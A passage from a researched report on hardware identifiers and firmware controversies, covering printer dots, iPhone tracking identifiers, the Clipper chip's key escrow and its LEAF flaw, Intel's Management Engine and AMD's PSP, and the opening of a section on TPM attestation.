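The practice has continued for two decades since it was exposed, and no maker is known to have ended it in response to the protest. According to the encyclopedia article *Printer steganography*, manufacturers do not publish the codes, and the support material for most affected printers does not mention them. The main change is that users who know about the dots can now hide them on some printers, though they still cannot turn them off. In 2018 researchers at TU Dresden, a German university, released software that reads a printer's pattern and prints extra yellow dots over it to make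 the page anonymous.

### From a fixed number to a permission prompt on iPhones

Early iPhones had a fixed number, the unique device identifier (UDID), that every app could read. Companies could use it to match records, as they could with the Pentium III number, but more easily, because their apps were already installed on users' phones.

After complaints about privacy, Apple introduced a separate advertising number in 2012, and in May 2013 it stopped accepting apps that read the UDID. The owner could reset the new number at any time, which made the phone look like a different one to advertisers. But apps could still read the number by default, so the owner had to know it existed and find the right setting.

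On 26 April 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) describes this as effectively a move from opt-out to opt-in. Owners can also block apps from asking. An app without permission receives a string of zeros in place of the advertising identifier. Abbadia (2020) confirmed in a July 2026 update to *IDFA in 2026* that the rules still work this way.

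The analytics firm Adjust put the share of people who agreed to tracking at 16% in May 2021 and 25% in its 2022 report, with games at up to 30%, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. A competitor, AppsFlyer (2025), reported in April 2025 that rates had climbed steadily since Apple's prompt appeared. Its averages were just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany, according to IT Brief UK.

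The firms cover different apps and countries and may count differently, so these figures do not show that consent doubled between 2022 and 2025. If 100 people install an app, 60 see the prompt and 30 agree, the rate is 50% of those asked but 30% of all users. Both firms also sell services to advertisers, who would like to hear that consent is rising. Even the highest of these averages leaves about half of users outside the system. Few of them would have left it when doing so meant searching through the settings.

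The wording of a permission prompt also affects how many people opt in. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed 11,000 adults in the US and UK either the prompt that Apple requires from other companies or the one it uses for personalised advertising in its own apps. The opt-in rate was 12.4 percentage points lower for the prompt required from other companies, which asks about "tracking". People may choose differently on their own phones than in a survey, but random assignment makes the wording and layout the likely cause of the gap. Apple controls the wording and layout of both prompts and has its own advertising business.

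The prompt limits what apps can read, but the phone keeps its other permanent numbers, such as the IMEI, which mobile networks still use.

### Readers, visibility and reset

| Identifier | Who can read it | What the owner sees | Can the owner change it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III serial number | Any program on the computer | A control utility, if installed | No, only hide it | Withdrawn |
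| PPIN | Privileged software on the server | A firmware menu on some machines | No, only hide it | Accepted |
| Printer dots | Anyone with the page and the code | Nothing without magnification or blue light | No | Kept despite protest |
| UDID | Any app, until Apple withdrew access | No prompt | No | Withdrawn from apps |
| Advertising number | Apps that have permission | A prompt | Yes | Made opt-in |

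Neither Xeon nor Pentium III owners could change their processor's number, but only the Pentium III faced a boycott, so permanence alone does not provoke a protest. Any program or app could read the two numbers that makers withdrew, which exposed them to many companies with a commercial reason to match their records. Printer dots fit this explanation less clearly, because anyone holding a page can photograph them but few people can connect them to a buyer.

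Poor visibility can delay protest against an identifier without determining the outcome. Few people could object to the printer dots before 2004, but printer companies did not stop using them after a public explanation of how to read them.

A reset option suits some identifiers much better than others. Apple could let owners change the advertising number because advertisers can still use a number that lasts for months. A number that the owner could change would be nearly useless to a data centre technician who has to find the same chip again, or to an investigator who has to find the same printer. For those identifiers, the practical way to protect privacy is to limit who can read the number.

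## The Clipper chip and government-held keys, 1993 to 1996

Limiting who can read a secret number protects people only if they trust those who can read it. The US government ran into this problem with the Clipper chip, which it announced nearly six years before Intel announced the Pentium III serial number. Each chip had its own number and secret key. Two government agencies would each hold half of the key and release it only for a lawful wiretap. Cryptographers, privacy groups and computer companies objected, and few people outside government bought the chip. By 1996, officials were working on replacement schemes.

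### The case for the chip

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a telephone encryption box that fitted between the base of an ordinary phone and its handset and scrambled calls to anyone with a matching box. Blaze (2011) writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The government persuaded AT&T to replace the box's cipher, the published Data Encryption Standard (DES), with a chip from the National Security Agency (NSA), and agreed to buy a large number of the new boxes. AT&T recalled the DES model.

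The White House presented the Clipper plan on 16 April 1993 as a voluntary programme, according to USACM (1994), a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, describes three choices as officials saw them. They could do nothing and gradually lose the ability to wiretap. They could promote weak encryption but leave businesses and individuals exposed. Or they could promote strong encryption and keep a way to decrypt it, an arrangement known as key escrow.

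A Clipper phone would have been more private than the phones people had. Almost nobody encrypted calls in 1993, and an eavesdropper could listen by attaching clips to the wires in an apartment building's basement. Clipper used 80-bit keys, which allowed about 16.8 million (2²⁴) times as many possible keys as the 56-bit keys of DES. Police would also have had to ask two agencies for a key, and the National Research Council thought the resulting records would deter officers from unauthorized wiretaps.

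Critics asked why a criminal would buy a phone that the police could tap. Senior officials accepted that careful criminals would not, but they were thinking of careless ones, who use whatever phone is at hand and would get unbreakable encryption without trying if it became a standard feature.

That argument depended on Clipper being in a great many phones, and the government could not require anyone to use it without a new law. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), the official specification, made use voluntary even for federal agencies. Officials therefore relied on incentives. They expected government purchases to lower the price, and they allowed companies to export Clipper products, whereas exporting other strong encryption required the kind of licence used for weapons.

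### How the police would open a call

When two Clipper phones connected, they first agreed on a session key, an 80-bit number used only for that call. The chips used it to encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret.

Each chip also sent a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). The LEAF mainly contained the session key, which the chip had encrypted with its unit key, a key that the factory had fixed in that particular chip.

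| Part of the field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 32 bits | Shows which chip sent the field |
| Wrapped session key | 80 bits | Lets anyone with the unit key recover the session key |
| Check value | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip detect a false or altered field |

The chip then encrypted the whole field with a family key, which was the same in every Clipper chip. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it received a field that passed the check. This rule was meant to stop people from using the cipher without sending the field that police needed to decrypt the call.

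Offices in the Departments of Commerce and the Treasury each held one component of every unit key. Combining the components meant comparing them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. If one component began 1011 and the other 0110, the key began 1101. An official who had only the 1011 learned nothing about the key, because the missing component could turn it into any four bits.

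A wiretap would then proceed in four steps.

1. Police intercept the encrypted call along with its LEAF.
2. They open the field with the family key and read the chip's serial number.
3. They give the number and proof of their legal authority to the two agencies, and each agency releases its component.
4. They combine the components into the unit key, unwrap the session key and decrypt the call.

One chip's unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of a conversation, because both phones used the same session key. It would also decrypt any other recorded call from that chip, since the unit key never changed. The government planned equipment that would delete the key when a court order expired, but the interim system still lacked this function in early 1996.

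The Clipper chip included a hardware identifier as well as a way to listen to calls. Anyone with the family key who intercepted a call could tell which chip had made it, without help from either escrow agency.

### The 16-bit check

The NSA gave Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, samples of a plug-in computer card containing a close relative of the Clipper chip, and agreed that he could publish what he found. In 1994 he reported that the check value was too short to guarantee that the government could decrypt a call.

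The check was only 16 bits long, so a meaningless field had about one chance in 65,536 of passing. Even in 1993, a computer could make that many attempts. Someone could therefore build a device that used Skipjack and worked with ordinary Clipper equipment, but whose field would be useless to the police. A 64-bit check would have required about 281 trillion times as many attempts.

The flaw affected only the government's access, which was the reason for having the chip. It did not help eavesdroppers listen to Clipper users. The New York Times put the story at the top of its front page.

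In its reply to Blaze that June, NIST (1994) maintained that the design had met its basic objective and was "still the only such technology available today". The reply is defensible. By the National Research Council's reasoning, a key escrow system only has to be harder to bypass than a separate encryption system is to build, because a criminal who finds bypassing it too difficult will use a separate system instead. Anyone capable of exploiting the short check could have used other encryption software anyway.

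The government had chosen a special chip over cheaper software mainly because hardware is harder to tamper with. Blaze defeated the police access mechanism without opening the chip, so buyers were paying for tamper resistance that didn't preserve that access, which was its main purpose.

### Petition, poll and public comments

On 24 January 1994, leading cryptographers wrote to President Clinton asking him to withdraw the proposal. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a public interest group, then invited anyone on the internet to add their name, as CPSR's *Electronic Petition to Oppose Clipper* explains. The petition gathered 10,000 signatures in two weeks and more than 47,000 by 29 April, when CPSR delivered it to the White House. CPSR's *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (1994) called it the largest electronic petition yet.

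The petition's signers included people at more than 1,300 companies, among them Microsoft, IBM and AT&T, and nearly a thousand people at government and military sites. They signed as individuals, so the petition is not evidence of what their employers thought. *Who Should Keep the Keys?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 1994), a Time magazine article, counted two dozen companies and trade groups against Clipper. "Industry is unanimous on this," said Jim Burger, a lobbyist for Apple, although AT&T was selling the product.

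The same article reported a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans. Two-thirds thought it more important to protect the privacy of phone calls than to preserve police wiretaps, and 80% opposed Clipper after the pollsters described it to them. The 80% figure is weaker evidence, because many respondents had probably not heard of the chip before and were relying only on that description.

The official comments were even more lopsided. *Privacy on the Line* (Diffie and Landau, 2007) counts two letters in favour and 300 against. Whitfield Diffie had signed the petition, but the National Research Council, which had no such stake, also described the comments as a "near-unanimous condemnation". The government, which unlike Intel five years later had no customers to lose, adopted the standard anyway in February 1994.

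Much of the criticism concerned the two agencies that held the keys. Both belonged to the executive branch and ultimately answered to the president, and the Treasury had its own investigators who could conduct wiretaps. The Justice Department's rules for releasing keys also stated that a defendant could not have wiretap evidence excluded from a trial because an agency had broken those rules.

The secrecy of the cipher, Skipjack, caused further suspicion. Outside experts with security clearances had examined it and found no shortcut for breaking it, though they had limited time. Even if they were right, a buyer could not test whether the chip in a particular phone contained Skipjack.

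People also feared that the voluntary chip would become compulsory. The Clinton administration said it had no intention of banning other encryption. The National Research Council pointed out that no administration can bind the next one, and that a ban would be easier to introduce once Clipper was widely used.

On the day the petition was delivered, CPSR announced the creation of EPIC, the privacy group that later helped organise the Pentium III boycott.

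### Who bought it

The government was to be the first customer. In *Clipper Encryption*, a February 1993 briefing for the White House, FBI director Sessions (1993) proposed buying 9,000 of AT&T's encryption devices at about $1,000 each, probably with money from seized criminal assets. A year later, CPSR (1994) put anticipated Clipper purchases at 70,000.

By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 boxes across four models, only two of which contained the Clipper chip. The other two used AT&T's own ciphers, and the government held no keys to them. If the total includes the FBI's 9,000, all other customers bought 1,000 to 6,000 boxes of any kind. Most of the government's boxes sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to the photo caption *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. Blaze recalls that no other company ever brought a full Clipper product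 to market.

The same technology had better prospects inside the government. The NSA invited bids for 750,000 Fortezza cards to secure the Defense Department's messages. The cards used Clipper's cipher and the same two key holders. An employer holding the keys to its employees' official messages is very different from a government holding the keys to its citizens' phone calls, and the National Research Council saw few problems with government key holders for government work.

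### A gradual retreat

The government never announced a single date on which it abandoned Clipper. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, that the administration was willing to work with industry on a different system. The new system would be cheaper and exportable, could run in software, and would not rely on a secret cipher. It would also let people choose private companies to hold their keys.

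In 1995 officials offered to relax export rules for software with keys of up to 64 bits, provided that approved agents held copies of the keys. Industry was unhappy with this too, and later versions, called "key recovery", were no better received. On 14 January 2000 the government issued new export rules that the computer industry regarded as a victory, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000). The rules removed most of the government's leverage over manufacturers. NIST formally withdrew the Clipper standard in October 2015, long after it had become obsolete.

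The harm that officials had predicted was slow to appear. US authorities reported 3,194 wiretaps for 2010. Blaze notes that police encountered encryption in six of them and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. He thinks investigators adapted by getting messages or keys from the computers at either end. The figures may understate the problem, since they omit wiretaps that police did not attempt because they expected encryption.

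### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Distrust of the key holders is the best documented of the usual explanations. It was one of the main criticisms in the public debate, the poll results are consistent with it, and Gore's offer of private key holders responded directly to it. The FBI had foreseen the danger, since Sessions told the White House that the system must create "a strong perception that it is faultless". But this is evidence about opinion. It is much harder to show that distrust kept people from buying, and AT&T's boxes without government-held keys did not sell in large numbers either.

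Blaze's discovery came too late to explain the opposition, since the comment period had ended and CPSR had delivered its petition before newspapers reported the flaw. The flaw embarrassed the government and may have hastened the end of key escrow, but Blaze believes the policy would have failed anyway.

He gives more weight to cost, and the sales figures support him. By the mid-1990s, software could encrypt data for almost nothing, while Clipper required special hardware. The chip cost about $10 in bulk, but the phone box cost more than $1,000. One large company told the National Research Council that most of its desktop computers had no slot for a Fortezza card. Few people wanted to pay that much to encrypt phone calls, regardless of who held the keys.

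The claim that foreign customers refused to buy Clipper products has the least evidence, although Nvidia still cited Clipper in 2025 when it argued against backdoors in AI chips. Apple's lobbyist and others predicted a refusal. This was reasonable, because a foreign company had little reason to choose a phone that American officials could tap if it could get an equally strong one without that feature. But the prediction came from companies that wanted the plan dropped, and no known sales data test it. Clipper had only one manufacturer and hardly any buyers in the United States, so foreign customers had very few products to refuse.

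## Intel's Management Engine and AMD's Platform Security Processor

Intel has included its Management Engine in nearly every chipset since 2008, and AMD has built its Platform Security Processor (PSP) into its processors since about 2013. Customers could avoid the Clipper chip by not buying a particular phone, but they had no such choice with these. Both are management processors that start before the main processor and run firmware the owner cannot replace. Free software groups, security researchers and the digital rights group EFF campaigned for ways to inspect or disable them, but both companies kept them. Intel built an off setting for US government buyers, which outside researchers discovered in 2017, but it has never offered the public a supported version.

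### What the two processors do

The Management Engine is part of the chipset, which connects the main processor to disks, network ports and other devices. Intel (2022) says in a security white paper that the engine has a 32-bit processor based on the old Intel 486 design and up to 1,920 KB of internal memory that the main processor cannot reach. Intel now calls it the Converged Security and Management Engine.

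When the PC powers on, permanent code in the chipset loads the engine's firmware from the flash chip that also holds the boot firmware. The engine configures the clocks that synchronize other components, checks and loads firmware for several of them, and helps start the main processor.

Ordinary users also rely on the Management Engine, usually without knowing it. It can serve as a TPM, which stores the keys for disk encryption. If the computer's maker has enabled this option, it helps check that the boot firmware is the maker's own version. Some video services use it to protect films against copying.

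Accounts differ on how much of the computer the engine can reach. Intel's paper mentions a limited number of interfaces, including wired and wireless networking, while EFF wrote that the engine had direct access to memory, screen, keyboard and network. Skochinsky and Corna, two hobbyist reverse engineers, explained in their December 2017 talk *Intel ME* that the engine can read and write main memory without involving the main processor, except for some protected areas. They knew of no direct access to most other hardware, and doubted that the engine could read the screen's contents directly.

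Critics often added that the engine runs even when the PC is off. Skochinsky and Corna found this partly true. If the engine has a separate power line, it can keep running while the main processor sleeps, but it can then use only its own small memory, and it shuts down after a time.

AMD's PSP is an ARM processor core on the same piece of silicon as the main processor. It starts first, sets up main memory, and finds and checks the boot firmware before it lets the main cores run. It also provides a TPM and random numbers for encryption. In 2019 a Berlin security group read the flash chip of a Lenovo laptop and found that the PSP's firmware resembled a small operating system, with unrestricted access to the memory that applications use. Some critics also said the PSP could use the network, but the Berlin findings concerned memory and neither confirm nor rule out that claim.

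### Remote control for company administrators

Active Management Technology (AMT) is a program that runs on the Management Engine in business PCs sold under Intel's vPro brand. An administrator can use it to see a remote PC's screen, control its keyboard, switch it on or off, and start it from a disk image stored elsewhere. The engine has its own connection to the network hardware, so AMT works even when Windows has crashed or the PC is off but plugged in.

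Intel originally built the engine for remote management. It announced AMT in 2004, shipped it in a network chip in 2005 and moved it into the chipset in 2006. From 2007 it also sold versions of the engine without AMT and used them for other tasks, such as controlling fans. Skochinsky and Corna thought it logical for Intel to reuse the existing processor instead of adding another. Many home PCs therefore contain a processor designed for remote management but not the software to do it.

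Even on a business PC, AMT does not accept commands until somebody sets it up with a password, a step called provisioning. EFF noted that PCs commonly arrived with AMT enabled but not provisioned.

For some years the engine could also disable a stolen laptop, if the owner had enrolled it in Intel's Anti-Theft service and kept up the subscription. Intel could lock the laptop by sending a signed command, which it called a "poison pill", and later versions could receive the command over a 3G connection. Intel removed the function from version 10 of the firmware in 2014 and closed the service in 2015. EFF listed anti-theft tracking and remote wiping among the engine's modules in 2017, but new machines no longer had them by then.

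### Why owners cannot easily inspect or remove them

The engine's permanent code refuses any firmware that Intel has not signed. An owner can therefore write a replacement but cannot run it.

Intel also keeps the source code secret. For a while, outsiders could not properly read even the machine code of version 11, because Intel had compressed it using unpublished tables. Researchers at Positive Technologies, a Moscow security firm, worked out the tables and released a tool to unpack the firmware, according to the firm's *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*.

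Deleting the Management Engine's firmware is not an option either, because the main processor needs the engine to start. Without valid firmware, PCs from about 2009 onwards may start but shut down after 30 minutes, and newer ones may not start at all.

EFF argued that secrecy made it impossible for customers to audit the code. Skochinsky and Corna disagreed, because researchers had found all the publicly known flaws without the source code. They preferred to study the machine code, since that is what the hardware runs, but admitted that this work takes a long time. The most serious flaw in AMT went unnoticed for seven years, according to Techdirt's *Recent Intel Chipsets Have A Built-In Hidden Computer, Running Minix*. Inspection was possible despite the secrecy, but only a few people had the skills and patience to do it.

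### The flaws of 2017 and 2018

| Made public | Component | Products | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2017 | AMT and related business tools | PCs with first- to seventh-generation Core processors | 9.8 out of 10 over a network, 8.4 for a local user |
| 20 November 2017 | Management Engine, including server and tablet versions | First- to eighth-generation Core, and some Xeon, Atom, Pentium and Celeron processors | Eight flaws, rated 6.7 to 8.2 |
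| January 2018 | PSP | AMD processors | Could expose passwords and certificates |
| March 2018 | PSP and AMD chipsets | Ryzen and Epyc processors | Genuine, but less severe than the finders claimed |

The May 2017 flaw let an attacker on the network get past AMT's password check and gain the same powers as the company's own technicians. The attacker could use the PC's screen and keyboard remotely, install another operating system and, with some effort, steal the password for the encrypted disk. But as EFF explained, controlling AMT did not let the attacker run code on the engine, so they could not read memory directly.

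Only PCs with AMT set up were open to attack over the network. In its May advisory, Intel (2017) also described a local attack, in which a user without administrator rights could set up AMT and then control the machine. Both attacks were a real danger to businesses, but consumer PCs with consumer firmware were not vulnerable to either. NIST's *CVE-2017-5689 Detail* records that the US government added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in January 2022, nearly five years after Intel had announced a fix.

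The eight flaws Intel disclosed in November had lower scores but affected more kinds of machines, because several were in the engine itself and not in AMT. Intel had reviewed its firmware after outside researchers reported problems, and it credited Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies with first finding three of the flaws. A successful attacker could run code that neither the user nor the operating system could see. They could also impersonate the engine, which would undermine any attestation that relied on it. Intel (2017) stated that seven of the flaws required local or physical access. The eighth might work over a network, but only for someone who already had administrator access.

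Signed firmware made these flaws harder to deal with. Two of them affected business machines running versions 6 and 7 of the engine, which Intel no longer supported and did not plan to update. The owners could not write their own fix, because the engine would have rejected firmware without Intel's signature. The researchers also warned that someone able to write to the flash chip could reinstall an older, flawed version, which the engine would accept because Intel had signed it.

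Researchers found similar problems in AMD's products. In September 2017 Cfir Cohen of Google reported a flaw in part of the PSP, and the flaw became public the following January. In March 2018 the Israeli firm CTS Labs announced several flaws after giving AMD only 24 hours to respond, and some observers accused the firm of trying to move AMD's share price. Independent experts agreed that the flaws existed, but an attacker needed administrator access to use them. AMD announced firmware updates.

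### An attack that needed no flaw

In June 2017 Microsoft reported that a hacking group it calls PLATINUM was using AMT to move files between computers it had already broken into. The group's tool sent data through a text connection that AMT provides for administrators. This traffic passes through the engine's own network software, so a firewall on the PC could not detect or block it.

Microsoft had found the tool on only a handful of computers, all at organisations in Southeast Asia. The connection is off by default, and PLATINUM needed administrator rights and AMT credentials to use it. Threatpost noted that the group usually targeted government agencies, defence contractors and telecommunications companies. Microsoft and Intel both stressed that the tool misused a feature and did not exploit a flaw.

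Their distinction is accurate, but it means that no patch could solve the problem. A channel that bypasses the operating system so that administrators can repair it also bypasses the security software running on it. Microsoft said, however, that its paid security product could recognise the misuse from other activity on the PC.

### Demands for an off switch

Campaigners began objecting to the engine before anyone had found its worst flaws. The Free Software Foundation argues that users should be able to study and change all the software they run, and in *The Intel Management Engine* it called the engine an attack on users' freedom. It advised people who wanted an Intel machine to use an older one that had no engine or had it disabled. It also warned that AMD's PSP raised similar issues, so switching to AMD would not avoid the problem.

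Libreboot, a project that replaces manufacturers' boot firmware with free software, gave people a way to follow this advice. On PCs from about 2008 and earlier, an owner can disable the engine by changing a couple of values in the flash chip. The company Minifree has sold laptops with Libreboot, and with the engine absent or disabled, since at least 2015, but buyers had to accept old hardware.

EFF brought the complaint to a wider audience on 8 May 2017, a week after Intel announced the AMT flaw. It asked Intel to document the engine's modules, let customers audit the code and provide a supported way to disable the engine. If disabling it was impossible, EFF wanted Intel to offer minimal firmware that outsiders could check. It asked for a similar option on machines where the engine performs other security functions, so that owners could keep those functions and remove the rest.

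Intel replied with two factual corrections. The engine was in the chipset, not on the processor itself, and what EFF had called two AMT flaws were two consequences of a single flaw. EFF amended its article but kept its conclusions, which neither correction affected. Intel partly met the first demand in September 2020 by publishing the first version of its white paper on the engine's design. It has not published the source code or offered a supported way to turn the engine off.

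### What people managed to remove

Intel declined to provide a way to disable the engine, but hobbyists looked for one. In September 2016 the firmware developer Trammell Hudson erased the first 4 KB of the engine's firmware on a ThinkPad laptop. The laptop started normally and was still running hours later, past the 30-minute limit. Nicola Corna, then an engineering student in Milan, used the discovery to write a program called me_cleaner.

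The program works because Intel signed each partition of the firmware separately but protected the list of partitions with only a checksum, which anyone can recalculate. Corna could therefore delete whole partitions and correct the list without invalidating the remaining signatures. On one generation of machines, this reduced the firmware from 5 MiB to 84 KiB. Corna made several laptops unusable while developing the method.

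The remaining code prepares the hardware and turns off the 30-minute timer. Owners lose the engine's network software and therefore AMT, along with the built-in TPM and the ability to load extra applications onto the engine. They may also lose protected video playback and the ability to run the processor above its rated speed. Some computers fail to start afterwards. An expert who wants a simpler machine may accept these losses, but few office workers would risk breaking a laptop to remove something they have never noticed.

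Positive Technologies found an easier method in August 2017. In configuration files from tools that Intel supplies to motherboard makers, its researchers noticed a field with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable". High Assurance Platform was a security programme linked to the NSA. When the researchers set this one bit to 1, the engine prepared the hardware as usual and then stopped before launching its main programs.

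Intel confirmed the connection. In a statement in The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017), it said it had made the change for equipment manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the government programme. Intel added that it had done only limited testing of the setting and did not officially support it.

This weakened the argument that technical reasons prevented ordinary buyers from having an off switch. Intel had a better argument on security, because malicious software could use such a switch to disable protections that the owner wanted, so Intel treats unauthorised disabling of the engine as a vulnerability. But a setting that requires physical access, or one that locks when the PC starts, would reduce this risk, and Intel already used such a lock for the serial number in its server processors.

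The code that starts the hardware still runs when the HAP bit is set, and Positive Technologies warned that the setting gave no protection against errors in that code. The warning proved correct in November, when the newly disclosed flaws were found to affect machines with the engine "disabled" by any known method. The firmware developer Pearson (2017), in *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, objected to the word "disabled", saying that the engine was "limited but NOT disabled" and that the same was true of AMD's PSP.

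### The claim of a deliberate backdoor

The security researcher Damien Zammit helped popularise a more serious accusation in 2016. TechRepublic's *Is the Intel Management Engine a backdoor* summarised his argument that the engine could read all of memory and send network traffic without the main processor detecting it, and that the owner could not turn it off. Intel denied putting backdoors in its products and called its critics misinformed.

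Zammit was largely right about what the engine could do, but that does not show that anyone built it for spying. AMT is a documented product, and the company that sets it up holds the password. The 2017 flaws were serious, but nothing published about them shows that anyone at Intel created them on purpose. Researchers have been able to unpack the main firmware since 2017, and none is known to have reported a backdoor. This weakens the claim that the engine was built for spying but does not disprove it, because a deliberate weakness can look exactly like a programmer's mistake.

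Skochinsky and Corna judged the theory "pretty unlikely". They argued that AMT solved real problems for companies, and asked why a government that controlled Intel would have needed the HAP bit. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because an agency that knew of a backdoor would want to close it on its own computers. Positive Technologies suggested a more ordinary reason for the bit, that government agencies typically want to remove anything that might leak data. Both explanations fit the HAP bit, so it is poor evidence for either side.

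### Machines sold with the engine disabled

Several small computer makers used the hobbyists' work in their products. Purism, which sells laptops to people concerned about privacy, had petitioned Intel to supply processors without the engine or to release its source code. When that failed, Purism announced in March 2017 that it had erased most of the engine's firmware itself. In October it began setting the HAP bit as well. System76, which sells Linux computers, announced a similar plan in November, and the German firm Tuxedo Computers followed in March 2018 with an option in its boot firmware.

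Dell, a far larger company, was already selling laptops with the engine disabled. In December 2017 customers noticed that its website offered certain laptops with the engine "inoperable" for an extra fee. Dell told reporters that it had sold this option for some time, though not to the general public, and had listed it on the site by mistake. The laptops were for military, government and intelligence customers.

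Google, which runs huge numbers of servers, objected because it wanted to know what code they contained. Techdirt reported in 2017 that the company was looking to remove Intel's Management Engine from all of them. Google had far more buying power than any privacy group, but it still faced the problem that modern Intel systems might not start without the engine.

### The request to AMD

In March 2017, as AMD was launching its Ryzen processors, it took questions on Reddit. A user asked it to publish the PSP's source code, arguing that this would improve security and give AMD an advantage over Intel. According to Slashdot's *Message For AMD*, AMD answered that it had no plans to do so but that the user had made "a good argument". A second reply said the request had "CEO level attention", which Taiidan (2017) reported with some excitement to other firmware developers in *call on AMD to release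 src+specs+datasheets for ryzen*.

Libreboot urged its supporters to write to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, asking for the Platform Security Processor's source code. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, also called on AMD to release the code. In July, AMD executives said in a recorded talk that they had "no plans on releasing it to the public", as quoted in Slashdot's *AMD Has No Plans To Release PSP Code*. HotHardware's *AMD Confirms It Won't Opensource EPYC's Platform Security Processor Code* concluded that users would have to accept the decision.

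A few months later, soon after Intel's November disclosures, the campaigners got part of what they wanted when motherboard makers began shipping boot firmware with an option to disable the PSP. The option cannot remove the PSP completely, because the main cores do not run until the PSP has started them.

AMD has since been more open about another part of the start-up process. In 2011 it had published the source code of AGESA, which prepares the main processor and memory, but it stopped doing so after a few generations. In 2023 it released early code for openSIL, an open-source replacement that it planned to introduce in products from 2026. openSIL gives outsiders more of the boot firmware to inspect, but it runs on the main processor after the PSP has started it, and the PSP's own firmware remains closed.

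### New flaws and a Chinese accusation

As of 2026, Intel still offers no supported way to disable the engine. Libreboot remains active and released a stable version that January. The laptop maker Star Labs tells its customers in *The Intel Management Engine* that nobody can remove the engine because it turns on the main processor, and complains that many theories about the engine confuse it with AMT.

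Intel disclosed more flaws in the engine's firmware in July and September 2018 and again left some older processors unpatched. Equally deep flaws can occur in the main processor. In August 2024, researchers at the security firm IOActive presented Sinkclose, a flaw that could give an attacker lasting and undetectable control of a computer with an AMD processor. The flaw was in System Management Mode, a highly privileged state of the main processor, so removing the PSP would not have helped. Customers asked Intel whether its products had the same problem, and Intel's *Sinkclose* (2024) states that they did not.

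The Cybersecurity Association of China revived the backdoor claim on 16 October 2024, when it called for a security review of Intel products sold in the country. According to Law's *Chinese trade body accuses Intel of intentionally backdooring its products* (2024), it alleged that almost all Intel processors since 2008 had contained a backdoor. It also linked the Management Engine to the NSA. The association is an industry group, not a government body, but Reuters (2024) noted its close ties to the Chinese state and reported that its accusations could lead the country's internet regulator to open a review.

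The association is not known to have produced new technical evidence about the engine, which was one item in a much broader political and commercial dispute. It also complained about recent flaws in Intel's main processors, crashes in high-end desktop chips, and Intel's support for US policy against the Chinese chip industry.

Intel's China unit replied the next day that it had always put product safety and quality first and would clarify any concerns with the authorities. Intel had good reason to be polite, because China had provided over a quarter of its revenue in the previous year, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Denies Chinese Claims Of Security Issues*.

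### Why buyers stayed

No known sales figures show that Intel or AMD lost a noticeable number of customers because of the campaigns. The main reason is probably that buyers had no alternative. In 1999 people who disliked the Pentium III's serial number could buy an AMD processor without one. By 2017 both companies had put a management processor in nearly everything they sold for PCs, and most PC software ran only on their chips.

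Purism and System76 bought Intel processors for their laptops and disabled the Management Engine themselves, so these protest products did not take business from Intel. Google was similarly trying to remove the engine from its servers rather than replace the servers.

The largest customers also had less to complain about than home users. Companies had asked for remote management and could leave AMT off, while some government agencies could order machines with the engine shut down. The campaign therefore lacked the buyers with the most leverage. The remaining critics were mostly experts and free software supporters, who could embarrass Intel but bought few processors.

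Home users had little reason to join them. The worst flaw did not affect consumer PCs, and the engine did nothing visible to make people curious about it. The objection was also hard to turn into a simple demand. Intel could hide the Pentium III's serial number and every program would still run, but a computer without any engine firmware might not start. Campaigners had to ask for a smaller engine, or one that stopped after doing its work, and those demands were difficult to organise a boycott around.

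## The TPM, Pluton and the Windows 11 requirement

Two separate disputes have centred on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores a computer's keys and signs reports about the software the computer has started. In the early 2000s, critics feared that the TPM would let software companies and governments control PCs remotely, and Microsoft dropped most of the plan that had alarmed them. Since 2021, people have argued about Windows 11, which requires a TPM and other hardware that many working PCs lack. Microsoft has kept that requirement but has given owners of older PCs two more years of security updates.

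### How a computer reports what it started

A TPM contains registers that no program can set to a value of its choice. A program can only extend a register, by giving the TPM a fingerprint (a hash) to mix into the old value. The TPM joins the two end to end, hashes them together and stores the result:

new value = H(old value ‖ fingerprint)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the values on either side of it. The registers that record the start-up process reset to zero only when the computer restarts. Attestation then takes five steps.

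1. When the PC powers on, a first piece of firmware (the root of trust) takes a fingerprint of the boot firmware and extends a register with it.
2. Each stage does the same for the next one before running it. The boot firmware records the operating system's loader, and the loader records the operating system's core.
3. An outside server asks for a report and sends a random number.
4. The TPM signs the register values and the random number with a key that stays inside it. The PC sends the result, along with a log of the fingerprints.
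5. The server checks the signature and the random number, recalculates the registers from the log, and compares everything with the values it expects.

A simplified example shows the effect of changing one file. Suppose fingerprints are three-digit numbers, and the TPM extends a register by multiplying the old value by 7, adding the new fingerprint and keeping the last three digits. On the second PC below, an attacker has altered the loader to steal passwords.

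| Component | Fingerprint, original PC | Register | Fingerprint, altered PC | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Restart) | | 000 | | 000 |
| Boot firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Loader | 583 | 467 | 919 | 803 |
| Operating system core | 267 | 536 | 267 | 888 |

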